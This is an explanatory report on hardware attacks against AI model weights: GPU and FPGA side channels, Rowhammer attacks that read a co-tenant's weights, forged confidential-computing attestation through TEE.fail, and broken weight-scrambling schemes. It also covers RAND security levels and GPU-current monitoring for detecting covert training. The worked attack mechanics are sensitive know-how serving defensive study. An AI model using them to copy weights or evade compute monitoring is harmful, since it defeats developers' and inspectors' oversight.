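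A developer can also add $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$ to $\mathbf{W}$ before shipping the model, so that the chip holds one full table in which almost every weight has changed slightly. The changes still follow a pattern, because eight suitable rows and eight suitable columns of a rank-8 table determine all the others. *LoREnc* (2026), a proposal for encrypting models and adapters on devices, warns that this kind of structure can help attackers and cites a method that reconstructs the base model from a collection of merged versions. A side-channel attacker would need very accurate weights to exploit the pattern, since the changes may be hardly larger than the errors in the recovered values.

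Finding each of those weights would take a lot of guessing. The estimate of up to $2^{44}$ combinations that Horvath and colleagues made for their long-range test comes from the eight products in each stored total:

$$s = w_8 x_8 + \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i x_i$$

Guessing all eight 16-bit weights together is infeasible because there are $2^{128}$ combinations. But if the first seven products stay the same in every run, their sum is a single unknown 32-bit number. The eighth weight adds about 12 bits, so the search covers about $2^{44}$ combinations.

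Even an attacker who could hold those seven products constant would have to repeat the search for every weight. Suppose a machine could compare a trillion guesses with a trace every second, and the attack used 4,000 averaged traces, as Kraken's long-range test did. Searching for one weight would take about 20 hours, and searching for the 64,000 adapter weights for one table would take a thousand such machines about seven weeks.

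A smarter search could reduce that. Fillo and colleagues determined the leading bits first, so they had to test fewer than 64,000 candidates for their 32-bit weight. Control over the inputs, which a language model's users lack, is probably the harder condition to meet.

### Whether integers make edge models easier

Qaiss and colleagues studied 16-bit floating-point numbers, while many edge devices use 8-bit integers to save memory and power. They suggest that integer models may be easier to attack, but did not test any.

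Integer arithmetic removes the rounding problem inside a sum. The chip typically adds 8-bit products into a 32-bit total, where changing a weight by 1 changes the result for every nonzero input. Each weight also has far fewer possible values, which Mohammadi and colleagues say makes one attack especially effective against networks with simplified weights.

The conversion to integers can reveal a little more. *Kraken* (Horvath and colleagues) notes that developers often scale each block of weights so that the largest one uses the full range. An attacker who knows the block size then knows that every block contains an extreme value, such as 127 or −127, but not which weight has it.

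Using integers does not solve the lack of variety in deeper layers, and may make it worse. The network still applies ReLU, and it usually rounds each layer's outputs to 8 bits, which leaves at most 256 different values for the next layer. Brosch and colleagues repeated their 8-bit experiment with weights from a trained layer and got results similar to those with random weights. However, their experiments used random inputs, so they did not test inputs produced by several earlier layers.

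Integer chips also tend to run more operations in parallel, and the published attacks on integer networks on the newer Jetson board did not go past the first layer. Edge models can be deep too. The networks in the TPUXtract experiments on Google's Edge TPU had between 28 and 242 layers. The most vulnerable combination is probably a shallow integer network on a simple processor that does one multiplication at a time. For deep networks on parallel chips, integer arithmetic removes one obstacle to extraction, but the depth and parallelism remain.

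### Watching neurons switch on and off

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) describes another approach, which combines a probe with carefully chosen inputs and doesn't measure the totals. The probe only has to show whether a neuron is on or off, meaning whether ReLU passes its total along or turns it into zero.

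Suppose the neuron with weights 5, 1 and 4 also has a bias of −20. The attacker sets the second and third inputs to zero and raises the first until the neuron switches on, which happens at 4. Raising only the second input switches it on at 20, and raising only the third switches it on at 5. The weights are therefore in the proportion 1/4 to 1/20 to 1/5, or 5 to 1 to 4. Their absolute size does not matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias has no effect if the next layer's weights on that neuron's output are halved.

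In a real network, the attacker finds each switching point by repeatedly halving the gap between an input that turns a neuron on and one that turns it off. Each point gives one equation, and the attacker solves many of them together. After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the next. An attacker who can only query the model has trouble telling which neuron has switched, but a probe can show this directly.

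Coqueret and colleagues tested the probe on an ARM microcontroller. Its software calculates ReLU with a row of 32 ones or 32 zeros, depending on the sign of the total, so the two states differ in many bits. An algorithm sorted the traces into two groups without prior training on a known model. A single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time. They calculated that a majority vote among 13 traces would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

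Coqueret and colleagues then extracted complete networks. Their copy of a network with 1.7 million weights gave the same answer as the original on 93.2% of test pictures, and their copy of a shortened MobileNet with 5,234 weights did so on 88.4%. Most of the disagreement came from the last layer, which has no ReLU, so the attacker had to train the copy's last layer to imitate the original's answers. When they gave the MobileNet copy the true last layer, agreement rose to 99.56%.

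These complete extractions assumed a probe that is always right after one trace. Finding a switching point takes about 40 readings, and one wrong reading can ruin the result. At the measured accuracy of 85.9%, only 0.2% of the points would be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, 96.1% would be correct, which still leaves more than 100 bad equations for each first-layer neuron in the larger network. Coqueret and colleagues suggest ways to discard bad equations but have not tested them.

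Recording time is another constraint. Extracting the larger network took about 67 million queries. At 13 traces per query and ten runs a second, recording them would take almost three years, compared with six days for the small MobileNet. Errors grow with depth here too. The largest error in a MobileNet weight rose from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. The method also needs a chip that processes neurons one at a time in a known order, as a microcontroller does.

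Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction*, try to extract an image-recognition network without a probe, using only the top answer it returns. If such a method scaled to large models, it would also threaten cloud-hosted ones, since it needs no access to the hardware.

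## Which hardware attacks remain in a data centre?

A data centre keeps outsiders from probing its chips, but customers who share the hardware and people who can physically reach it may still be able to attack a model. In 2026, researchers showed that one user of a graphics card can read another user's model weights from its memory, though so far only on a workstation card. In 2025, another team used a cheap circuit in a server's memory slot to forge the attestation that a developer might check before releasing a model to the server, but the team did not take any model weights.

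### Sensors that a co-tenant can read

Measuring a chip's power use usually requires an instrument, but many chips have built-in sensors. Ordinary users can read a GPU's power and temperature sensors with a standard Nvidia command. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these readings to identify transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In their scenario, a cloud provider divides one GPU between two customers. Each gets separate memory and computing units, but the sensors measure the whole shared card.

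The team took seven readings a second for two minutes while models ran on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. Bigger models drew more power and warmed the card faster. From these patterns, a classifier identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and an image model's with 91%. It also identified the number of layers and the number of attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that relate pieces of the input to one another. The training and test recordings came from the same set of models, so the results mainly show that an attacker can recognise a design they have recorded before.

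Seven readings a second are far too few to reveal a model's weights. Nvidia told the researchers that these readings should be switched off in sensitive deployments, including GPUs split between customers.

Other attacks rely on timing. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a spy program that runs many small tasks on a shared GPU so that each layer of the victim's model takes longer to run. The attacker uses Nvidia's profiling software to record delays as the GPU switches between customers, and a neural network infers the model's layers from those delays. This attack reconstructed the architectures of two image classifiers, ZFNet and VGG16. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, attackers can no longer access the profiling counters that such methods used.

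A customer who shares an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, can configure part of it as a power sensor. When a neighbour's circuits draw more current, the voltage dips slightly and signals travel more slowly. The sensor detects this by counting how many gates in a chain a pulse passes in a fixed time. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes using such a sensor to recover the class of a neighbour's input picture. For a medical model, this could reveal whether a scan showed a malignant growth. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, cites earlier studies that recovered a network's structure by similar means. Sharing one FPGA between customers is still mostly a research idea, although cloud providers are exploring it.

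### Neighbours on separate GPUs

Giving each customer a whole GPU does not completely separate customers whose GPUs share a server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that one customer can detect another's activity by timing reads from the server's main memory.

The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own data. When the victim's GPU also uses main memory, a component called the IOMMU translates the addresses the GPU requests. The IOMMU stores recent translations, but when the victim uses many different parts of memory, the IOMMU has to look up new ones in tables that are also in main memory. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads and delay them. At the same transfer rate of 4 gigabytes per second, a victim that used a large area of memory delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds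 more than one that reused a small area.

This delay revealed how long a neighbouring language model spent on each answer, and therefore roughly how long the answer was. The estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean the attacker ranked every answer correctly by length. Because some models refuse requests with a short message, the attacker could also distinguish refusals from other answers with up to 95.5% accuracy. The channel did not reveal the model's architecture or weights.

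It also works only if the victim's model sends data to main memory steadily while it generates output, as some models do when they are too big for the GPU. A common production setup sent its data in bursts and leaked too little to be useful. Even in favourable conditions, the full attack succeeded on only about two thirds of newly started victim programs.

If the attacker has already planted a program on the victim's side, that program can use the same delays to send the attacker data at 20 bits per second. A 256-bit key would take 13 seconds to send, but a terabyte of weights would take more than 12,000 years. Song and colleagues nearly eliminated the signal by placing the attacker and victim on separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory.

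### Reading another customer's memory

The most serious co-tenant attack uses a physical flaw in memory chips to disable the barrier between users. The attacker can then read the weights exactly instead of inferring them from a signal.

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in rows of cells. Reading one row very rapidly can drain charge from the rows beside it and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer against page tables, the lists that record which parts of a GPU's memory each program may use. Nvidia GPUs keep these lists in the same memory as users' data.

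The attacker first hammers their own program's memory to find cells that flip. They then fill the GPU's memory and free the space around one of those cells when the GPU needs room for a new page table. They can detect this moment from a delay, because when memory is almost full, the GPU has to move other data out to make room for the page table.

Once a page table is in the right place, a single flipped bit can give the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory. For example, an entry in the attacker's table might point to page 20 (010100 in binary). Flipping one bit changes this to page 28 (011100). If the attacker has arranged for page 28 to hold another of their own page tables, their program can now edit that table to reach any page on the GPU.

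With this access, Lin and colleagues copied model weights from a language-model server that shared the GPU. They also stole cryptographic keys, but captured the full key in only 4.4% of attempts because the key was in memory for less than a thousandth of a second. Weights are easier to steal because they stay in memory for as long as the server runs. Scanning all 47 gigabytes of user memory took less than five minutes, whereas BarraCUDA needed ten days of recording for two layers.

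The attackers also took control of the whole server. Nvidia's driver, which runs on the main processor, accepted some messages from the GPU without checking them, and the attackers forged one to gain full administrator rights.

GPUBreach ran on an RTX A6000, a card common in workstations and available from cloud providers. The attack required the card's error correction to be off, and the team found two providers that turned it off by default on cards of this type. Nvidia recommended turning error correction on as the main defence.

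*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then broke that defence on the same model of card. Error correction repairs one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detects two. Earlier GPU attacks caused only 16 to 758 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, too few to overwhelm it. GPUThor caused about 114,000 by hammering the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection. Three flips in one block can pass undetected. Even when the card detects two, it takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted entry in that time.

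Both attacks targeted cards with GDDR6 memory. The most powerful data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and GPUBreach reports no known demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on it. The lack of a demonstration is only limited reassurance, because Nvidia has warned that several generations of its GPUs may be vulnerable, including Hopper and Blackwell, which are now common in data centres. It is also unknown whether the GPUBreach attack works on a GPU in confidential-computing mode.

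### What exclusive use of a machine removes

A developer can avoid co-tenants by renting more of the hardware. How much they need to rent depends on the attack:

| Attack | Shared hardware | What leaked | Exclusive use that stops a co-tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and temperature readings (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | GPU | Model family, layers and attention heads | Whole GPU |
| Spy program (Mohammadi and colleagues) | GPU | Architecture | Whole GPU |
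| Power sensor built by a co-tenant (*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*) | FPGA | Class of the input picture | Whole FPGA |
| Delays in main memory (Song and colleagues) | Memory controller | Answer length and refusals | Whole server, or a separate memory controller |
| GPUBreach (Lin and colleagues) | GPU, and then the server's operating system | Weights and cryptographic keys | Whole server |

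The last row says "whole server" because an attacker who gains administrator rights through one GPU can go on to control the others.

Exclusive use of a server keeps other customers' programs off it, but the developer could still install a malicious program by mistake. The GPUBreach attack needs no special permissions, so code hidden in a software library could carry it out. The server also remains connected to the provider's network, and in some clusters its GPUs share high-speed links with other customers' GPUs. *CloakLM* warns that one customer's GPU might access the memory of another's over these links.

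The cloud provider also still has access. Its administrators can look inside an ordinary rented machine without using Rowhammer, and its technicians can attach equipment to it. *CloakLM* describes an attack called Hermes that copied neural networks exactly by recording the unencrypted traffic between a server's processor and its GPU. Hermes, like Treff's attack on a USB stick, captured the model as it crossed a wire.

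### How GPU confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading a customer's data or models. It extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the main processor to the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how Nvidia does this on its H100 GPU, since the company has published few details. The main steps are:

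1. **The processor creates a protected virtual machine.** It encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that the cloud provider's software never has. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
2. **The GPU starts in a restricted mode.** It runs only firmware with a valid Nvidia signature, blocks most of the controls that the server could use to change its settings, and closes off most of its memory to outside access.
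3. **The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys.** The server carries their messages but cannot work out the keys.
4. **The hardware proves what it is.** The GPU produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and security settings. The signature traces back to a secret key that Nvidia built into the chip. The processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine. The developer's own service can check both reports before it releases the key to an encrypted model.
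5. **The weights cross to the GPU.** The virtual machine decrypts the model, encrypts it again with the keys from step 3 and places it in a memory area that both sides can reach. The GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. An administrator or a device on the connection sees only encrypted data.

The GPU also wipes its memory before another customer uses it, so that nothing is left behind for the next user to find.

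The weights are unencrypted once they reach the H100 GPU's memory. Nvidia relies on access controls there, partly because the memory is in the same package as the processor and has no exposed slot where someone could insert an interposer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later study of the same system by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, says that Nvidia's security model excludes attackers who open the package, because doing so is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

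Sources disagree about whether the newer Blackwell generation encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption as an improvement, although the researchers could not yet test a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both generations leave the memory unencrypted. If *CloakLM* is right, a laboratory that managed to probe the memory directly could still read the weights. *CloakLM* proposes scattering the weights around the memory so that a copied block is harder to interpret. It says that this would make theft more difficult but would not guarantee secrecy.

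Large models need several GPUs, so there are more connections to protect. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell encrypts the direct links between GPUs, while the H100 does not. Blackwell also lets a provider divide a group of linked GPUs between customers. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that customers cannot yet verify the software and settings that control this division, so they have to trust the provider on this.

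None of this encryption hides a chip's power use or radio emissions, so it does not stop antenna and probe attacks.

### TEE.fail: forging the proof

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that an operator with physical access could undermine step 4. The team built an interposer that fits between a server's memory module and its slot, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their setup cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

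The data passing through the interposer is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat knows the data behind it has repeated too. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers did not have this weakness, but the company changed the design to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

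Repeated ciphertexts can reveal a cryptographic key. When a processor signs a message, it generates a secret number, splits it into short chunks and uses each chunk to select an entry from a table. In a simplified example with chunks of two bits, the table has four entries, and the attacker has learned the ciphertext of each:

| Chunk of the secret number | Ciphertext of the selected entry |
|---|---|
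| 00 | A7 |
| 01 | 3F |
| 10 | B2 |
| 11 | 9C |

If the processor then uses entries with the ciphertexts 3F, 9C and A7, the chunks must be 01, 11 and 00. The attacker learns, without breaking the encryption, that the secret number is 011100, or 28.

For ECDSA, a common signature method, knowing this number is enough to calculate the permanent signing key. A signature contains two values, $r$ and $s$, which satisfy:

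$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

Here $k$ is the secret number, $d$ is the signing key, $h$ is a value calculated from the message, and $n$ is a public constant. Everything except $k$ and $d$ is known, so an attacker who learns $k$ can rearrange the equation:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n$$

Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key after monitoring a single signing operation. Their interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel and forced the processor to keep fetching it from memory instead of its caches. An attack like this therefore requires control of the server's software as well as physical access to the hardware, which Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says is needed for three minutes. A cloud operator has both, but a cleaner who can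 reach the server would still need to take over its operating system.

With the Intel key, the team could sign a report claiming that any software was running inside a genuine TEE. They also needed a GPU report, so they used a real one from a different computer. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that this worked because Nvidia's report did not include the identity of the virtual machine the GPU was serving. The team then ran two services, including an interface for a language model, without any protection, and both passed the checks meant to prove they were protected.

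The attack did not extract model weights, and it threatens them mainly through its forged reports. A developer's service might accept these reports and send the operator the key to an encrypted model. The operator could then decrypt the model on an unprotected machine and copy every weight. The researchers did not demonstrate this against an AI developer.

Reading the weights directly from encrypted memory would be harder. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight 16-bit weights, so an attacker's dictionary of every possible block would need $2^{128}$ entries. Other methods may avoid this problem. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by studying ciphertexts.

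Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came shortly before TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, they worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5. TEE.fail can therefore be used against the newest Intel and AMD protections, including those that Nvidia's confidential computing depends on. On AMD servers, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertexts from the provider's software, but it does not hide them from a device on the memory connection.

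### Replies from Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Intel says in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change this position. AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

That position is reasonable for customers who trust the data centre and fear only hackers or other customers, but less helpful for those who bought confidential computing because they did not want to trust the operator. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix the encryption in current processors with a software update, so a full repair will require new chips.

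Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are starting to check where a machine is. The services either ask for evidence that it is in a recognised cloud provider's building or accept only processors on an approved list. These checks can stop someone from attacking a server at home and passing it off as one in a secure data centre. They do less against a technician in an approved building, because the servers there pass the checks.

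Location checks also offer little protection from the government of the country where the data centre is. That government can order an operator to cooperate, plant an employee or seize the machines, and its laboratories may be able to try the chip-package attacks that Nvidia considers impractical. RAND warned in 2024 that developers would find weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services are willing to use state power at home.

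### What supply current reveals

Someone with access to a server can also measure how much current its GPU draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) studied this as a way to enforce agreements on AI development. An inspector would use the measurement to check that a company running an approved model was not secretly training another.

Kimpson placed a current probe around the extra power supply to an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The probe does not touch the chip or interrupt the current, but somebody has to get inside the server to fit it. In Kimpson's scenario, an inspector also has to record the GPU doing approved work beforehand.

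A detector learned the patterns in the GPU's electrical current when it was idle, processing prompts or generating answers, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

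The approach depends on recordings that contain only approved work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one type of secret training. The tests used a single GPU and a small model with 168 million weights, whereas developers train large models on thousands of GPUs.

An earlier study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), instead trained a classifier on GPU current using labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that it identified training with 97% accuracy on model families it had not been trained on. Some ways of disguising training reduced its detection rate to between 48% and 88%, although a second test for individual weight updates raised it to at least 98%.

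These measurements show what kind of work a GPU is doing, which could be valuable to a spy, but not the weights, because the probe picks up all the GPU's multiplying units at once. The model's architecture is a more realistic target, as Maia and colleagues' attack on a power cable suggests.

Someone might even be able to detect training without entering the server room. Many GPUs training a model together regularly pause to exchange results, and their power use drops. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for these regular drops in the power draw of a whole facility, but only in simulated data, with a drop of about 30% roughly once a second. In a real facility, cooling systems and other workloads could make the drops harder to find.

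### RAND's five security levels

How well a data centre can resist these attacks depends on how much its owner is willing to spend and give up. In 2024, RAND described five security levels for protecting model weights, each intended to stop a more capable attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. These are the measures most relevant to physical access and side channels:

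| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Physical access | Emissions and data leaving the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's ordinary data-centre security | No specific measures |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, authorised staff only, and a record of visitors | Encryption whenever weights travel |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Constant guarding or locks, and regular searches for intruders and hidden devices | Software that makes it harder for authorised users to copy weights |
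| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | More guards, detailed records of all access, and no personal or other devices near the weights | Protection against simple attacks on emissions, confidential computing, and hardware limits on the output rate |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision for everyone who enters, and rigorous inspection of equipment | An isolated network, added noise and delays, and constant response times |

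The threat model does not include insiders until level 3, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at level 2. A data centre with only level 2 security may keep strangers out but do little to stop a technician from installing an interposer. The searches at level 3 might find an interposer, and the device ban at level 4 should make it harder to bring one inside.

RAND recommends measures against emissions starting at level 4. It calls attacks that exploit these emissions TEMPEST, a government security term. Its level 5 recommendations target methods used in several published attacks. Added noise forces an attacker to collect more traces, and constant response times remove the delays that NightVision used to estimate a model's size.

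A hardware limit on the output rate makes large thefts slow. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, but the limit would not stop the theft of a short key.

RAND's experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But nearly all of them saw confidential computing as an important next step. TEE.fail, published more than a year later, weakens one of the main protections at level 4. The guards and searches at that level therefore have to protect the confidential computing as well as the model.

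### Building to the top level

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving security level 5 (SL5) was "currently not possible". Standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

RAND's assessment had changed by August 2026. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says operators can build level 5 facilities today with proven technology. Each facility would be built specifically to run trained models. Its system would be divided into separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The most important components would be kept simple enough for designers to prove mathematically that they work as intended.

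Part of the difference comes from a narrower goal. The 2024 levels covered the whole life of a model, including training, research and public use over the internet. The new design covers only running finished models, so its builders can remove many connections and features that an attacker could exploit. RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so its claim is based on the technology being available, not on tests of a finished facility.

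The facilities would be inflexible, with limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints make them unsuitable for many other uses. A public chatbot would be a poor fit, because millions of people need to reach it over the internet and its developer may want to update it every few weeks.

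## How well can a device protect its model from the person who holds it?

A device can stop its owner from simply copying the model, and it can make a physical attack slow and expensive. But it can't protect the model permanently, because to run the model it has to hold both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. Some devices fetch the key over the internet after an attestation check, but once the key arrives, it is inside hardware the owner holds.

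### One break, 100,000 devices

Every unit of an AI camera normally carries the same weights, so one successful break exposes the model in all of them, and the developer can't revoke the weights once a thief has copied them. A bank card also holds a secret that its owner might want, but each card has its own key. A thief who breaks one card gets into only one account, and the bank can cancel the card.

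Suppose a developer spends $2 million on a model and sells it in 100,000 cameras, or $20 per camera. A rival pays a laboratory $150,000 to extract it, including the price of a dozen ruined cameras. Because every camera holds the same weights, the rival gets the model for 7.5% of its development cost. If each camera held a different secret worth $20, the rival would spend 7,500 times what it gained.

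The developer pays for protection on every unit. A security chip that adds $5 to each camera costs $500,000 across the production run, and the rival has to defeat it only once. The chip deters the rival if it makes a break cost more than the copy is worth. The copy is probably worth less than $2 million, since a stolen model is risky to sell and loses value when a better one comes out. Because of that loss in value, it can be enough for the chip to delay the rival. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) expect a better model to replace a typical secret one within a few years or even months.

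Giving each camera its own encryption key is still worthwhile, because a key leaked from one camera won't decrypt files copied from the others, but the decrypted weights remain the same on every camera. Varying the weights slightly between cameras wouldn't prevent theft either, since a thief needs only one working version. It would stop an attacker from speeding up a side-channel attack by recording ten cameras at once, and the differences could show which camera a stolen copy came from.

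### Encryption and secure boot

Encrypting the stored model defeats someone who unpacks an app or reads a camera's storage chip. Decryption is also fast. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small computer with a Rockchip processor decrypted an 8-gigabyte language model in 0.9 seconds.

The decrypted copy in memory is still exposed, as *THEMIS* showed on phones. Huang and colleagues conclude from their survey of phone AI that protection has to cover every form the model takes on the device, including the loaded copy and any version the AI software converts it into.

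Secure boot makes the copy of the model loaded in memory harder to reach. The manufacturer permanently stores a verification key in the chip. When the device starts, the chip checks the signature on the first program before running it, that program checks the next one, and so on until the operating system is running. The owner then can't replace the operating system with one that copies the memory, and the same restriction would stop TPUXtract.

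A signature check does not help if a properly signed program contains a flaw, because the owner can exploit the flaw after the program passes the check. Many people "jailbreak" their phones this way. An owner can also briefly lower the supply voltage at the right instant, which can make the processor skip the check. Mohammadi and colleagues list this kind of voltage manipulation among active attacks, which are often easier to detect than passive listening, but detection matters little to an owner working at home.

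### Putting the whole model in a TEE

Many phones already have a trusted execution environment (TEE), Arm's TrustZone. The processor switches between a normal and a secure state, and the memory hardware blocks normal software from reading the secure regions. An owner who takes over the operating system still can't copy weights stored there.

The problem has been speed, because phone makers designed these environments for small jobs and the chip's AI accelerator, the NPU, usually belongs to the normal side. When Wang, Shi and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in TrustZone without special measures, it took 11.6 seconds to start and another 165 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

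TZ-LLM loads and decrypts the weights in the order the model uses them, so the calculation can begin before loading finishes. It also lets the TEE share the NPU with the ordinary operating system, which still does the scheduling. A driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE runs the secret calculations. The full driver has more than 60,000 lines, so running it inside the TEE would add much more code where a flaw could expose the model.

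Wang, Shi and colleagues found that TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average than an unprotected version to produce its first token, depending on the model and test, and generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The unprotected version also loaded its weights piece by piece, so an app that always keeps its model in memory would start faster than either. Even so, the slowdown is modest, given that TZ-LLM keeps all the weights away from ordinary software.

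TrustZone offers less protection against someone with instruments to probe the hardware. It restricts access to memory but does not by itself encrypt it. An owner who managed to tap the connection between the processor and its memory might still read the weights, although many phones make this difficult by stacking the memory on top of the processor. The owner could also measure the power drawn and radiation emitted during secure calculations, which may reveal information about the model.

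### Scrambled weights on an untrusted chip

On many devices, the TEE can't use the GPU or NPU, so running everything inside it can be extremely slow. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports a delay 112 times that of normal operation. Developers have therefore looked for ways to keep only part of the work in the TEE.

The simplest approach is to divide the model by layer. *Amulet* (2025) describes schemes that protect the first, middle or last layers in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and leave the rest outside, and notes that the exposed layers still contain some of what the model learned. An attacker can copy them, fill the gaps with layers from a similar public model and train the result on a little data. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), by Zhang, Gong and colleagues, examines the security of such partitions and proposes TEESlice, a design that trains the model so that only parts without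 private knowledge need to leave the TEE. The developer has to alter the model to use it.

A LoRA adapter is a natural place to make this division, because only the adapter is secret. However, the TEE and the GPU must then exchange data at every adapted layer. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this communication too slow and proposed protecting only the adapters that would help a thief most. This saves time but again exposes some of the secret weights.

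Other schemes scramble the weights so that the GPU can do the multiplication without having the originals. The small layer from the beginning of this report has inputs 3, 5 and 2 and two neurons whose weights are 5, 1, 4 and 2, 6, 3. The TEE doubles the first neuron's weights, triples the second's and swaps their order. The GPU receives 6, 18, 9 and 10, 2, 8, and returns totals of 126 and 56. The TEE divides these by 3 and 2 and swaps them back, which gives the correct totals of 28 and 42. This takes the TEE one division per neuron instead of a whole row of multiplications.

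In 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows*, showed how to undo this. Most developers adapt a public model, and the adapted weights stay close to the public ones. Scaling a neuron's weights changes their size but not their proportions. If the public model's two neurons were 5, 2, 4 and 2, 5, 3, an attacker could compare them with the scrambled ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have exactly the same proportions:

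| Scrambled weights | Similarity to public neuron 5, 2, 4 | Similarity to public neuron 2, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 18, 9 | 0.724 | **0.997** |
| 10, 2, 8 | **0.989** | 0.676 |

Once the matches reveal the swap, the attacker estimates the scaling and corrects it by training on less than 1% as much data as the developer used. This attack, ArrowMatch, broke all five scrambling schemes that Wang, Dong and colleagues tested, and worked almost as well as if the models had been unprotected.

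They proposed a stronger scheme, ArrowCloak, which also changes the proportions. For each neuron's list of weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the GPU receives:

$$\bar{\mathbf{w}}_i = p_i\mathbf{w}_i + q_i\mathbf{v}$$

The numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret and differ between neurons, while the mask $\mathbf{v}$ is the same for the whole layer. Sharing the mask keeps the TEE's work small, because the TEE multiplies the inputs by $\mathbf{v}$ once and subtracts the right amount of the result from each neuron's total.

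The shared mask was also the scheme's weakness. In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that every neuron in the layer has the same pattern, so an attacker can estimate it from the scrambled weights and remove it. The attacker can then match what remains to the public model as before. The researchers used no training data or queries to the protected model, and their copies of three image and text classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

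Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. Wang, Dong and colleagues had rewritten ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors, but a proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

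Using more masks makes the model harder to copy. In a test on a text classifier, raising the number from 64 to 512 cut the copy's agreement with the original from 95.5% to 48.1%, about what guessing between its two classes would achieve. But removing 512 masks from a layer with 768 by 768 weights takes about a third more multiplication than running the layer inside the TEE, so masking no longer saves the TEE any work.

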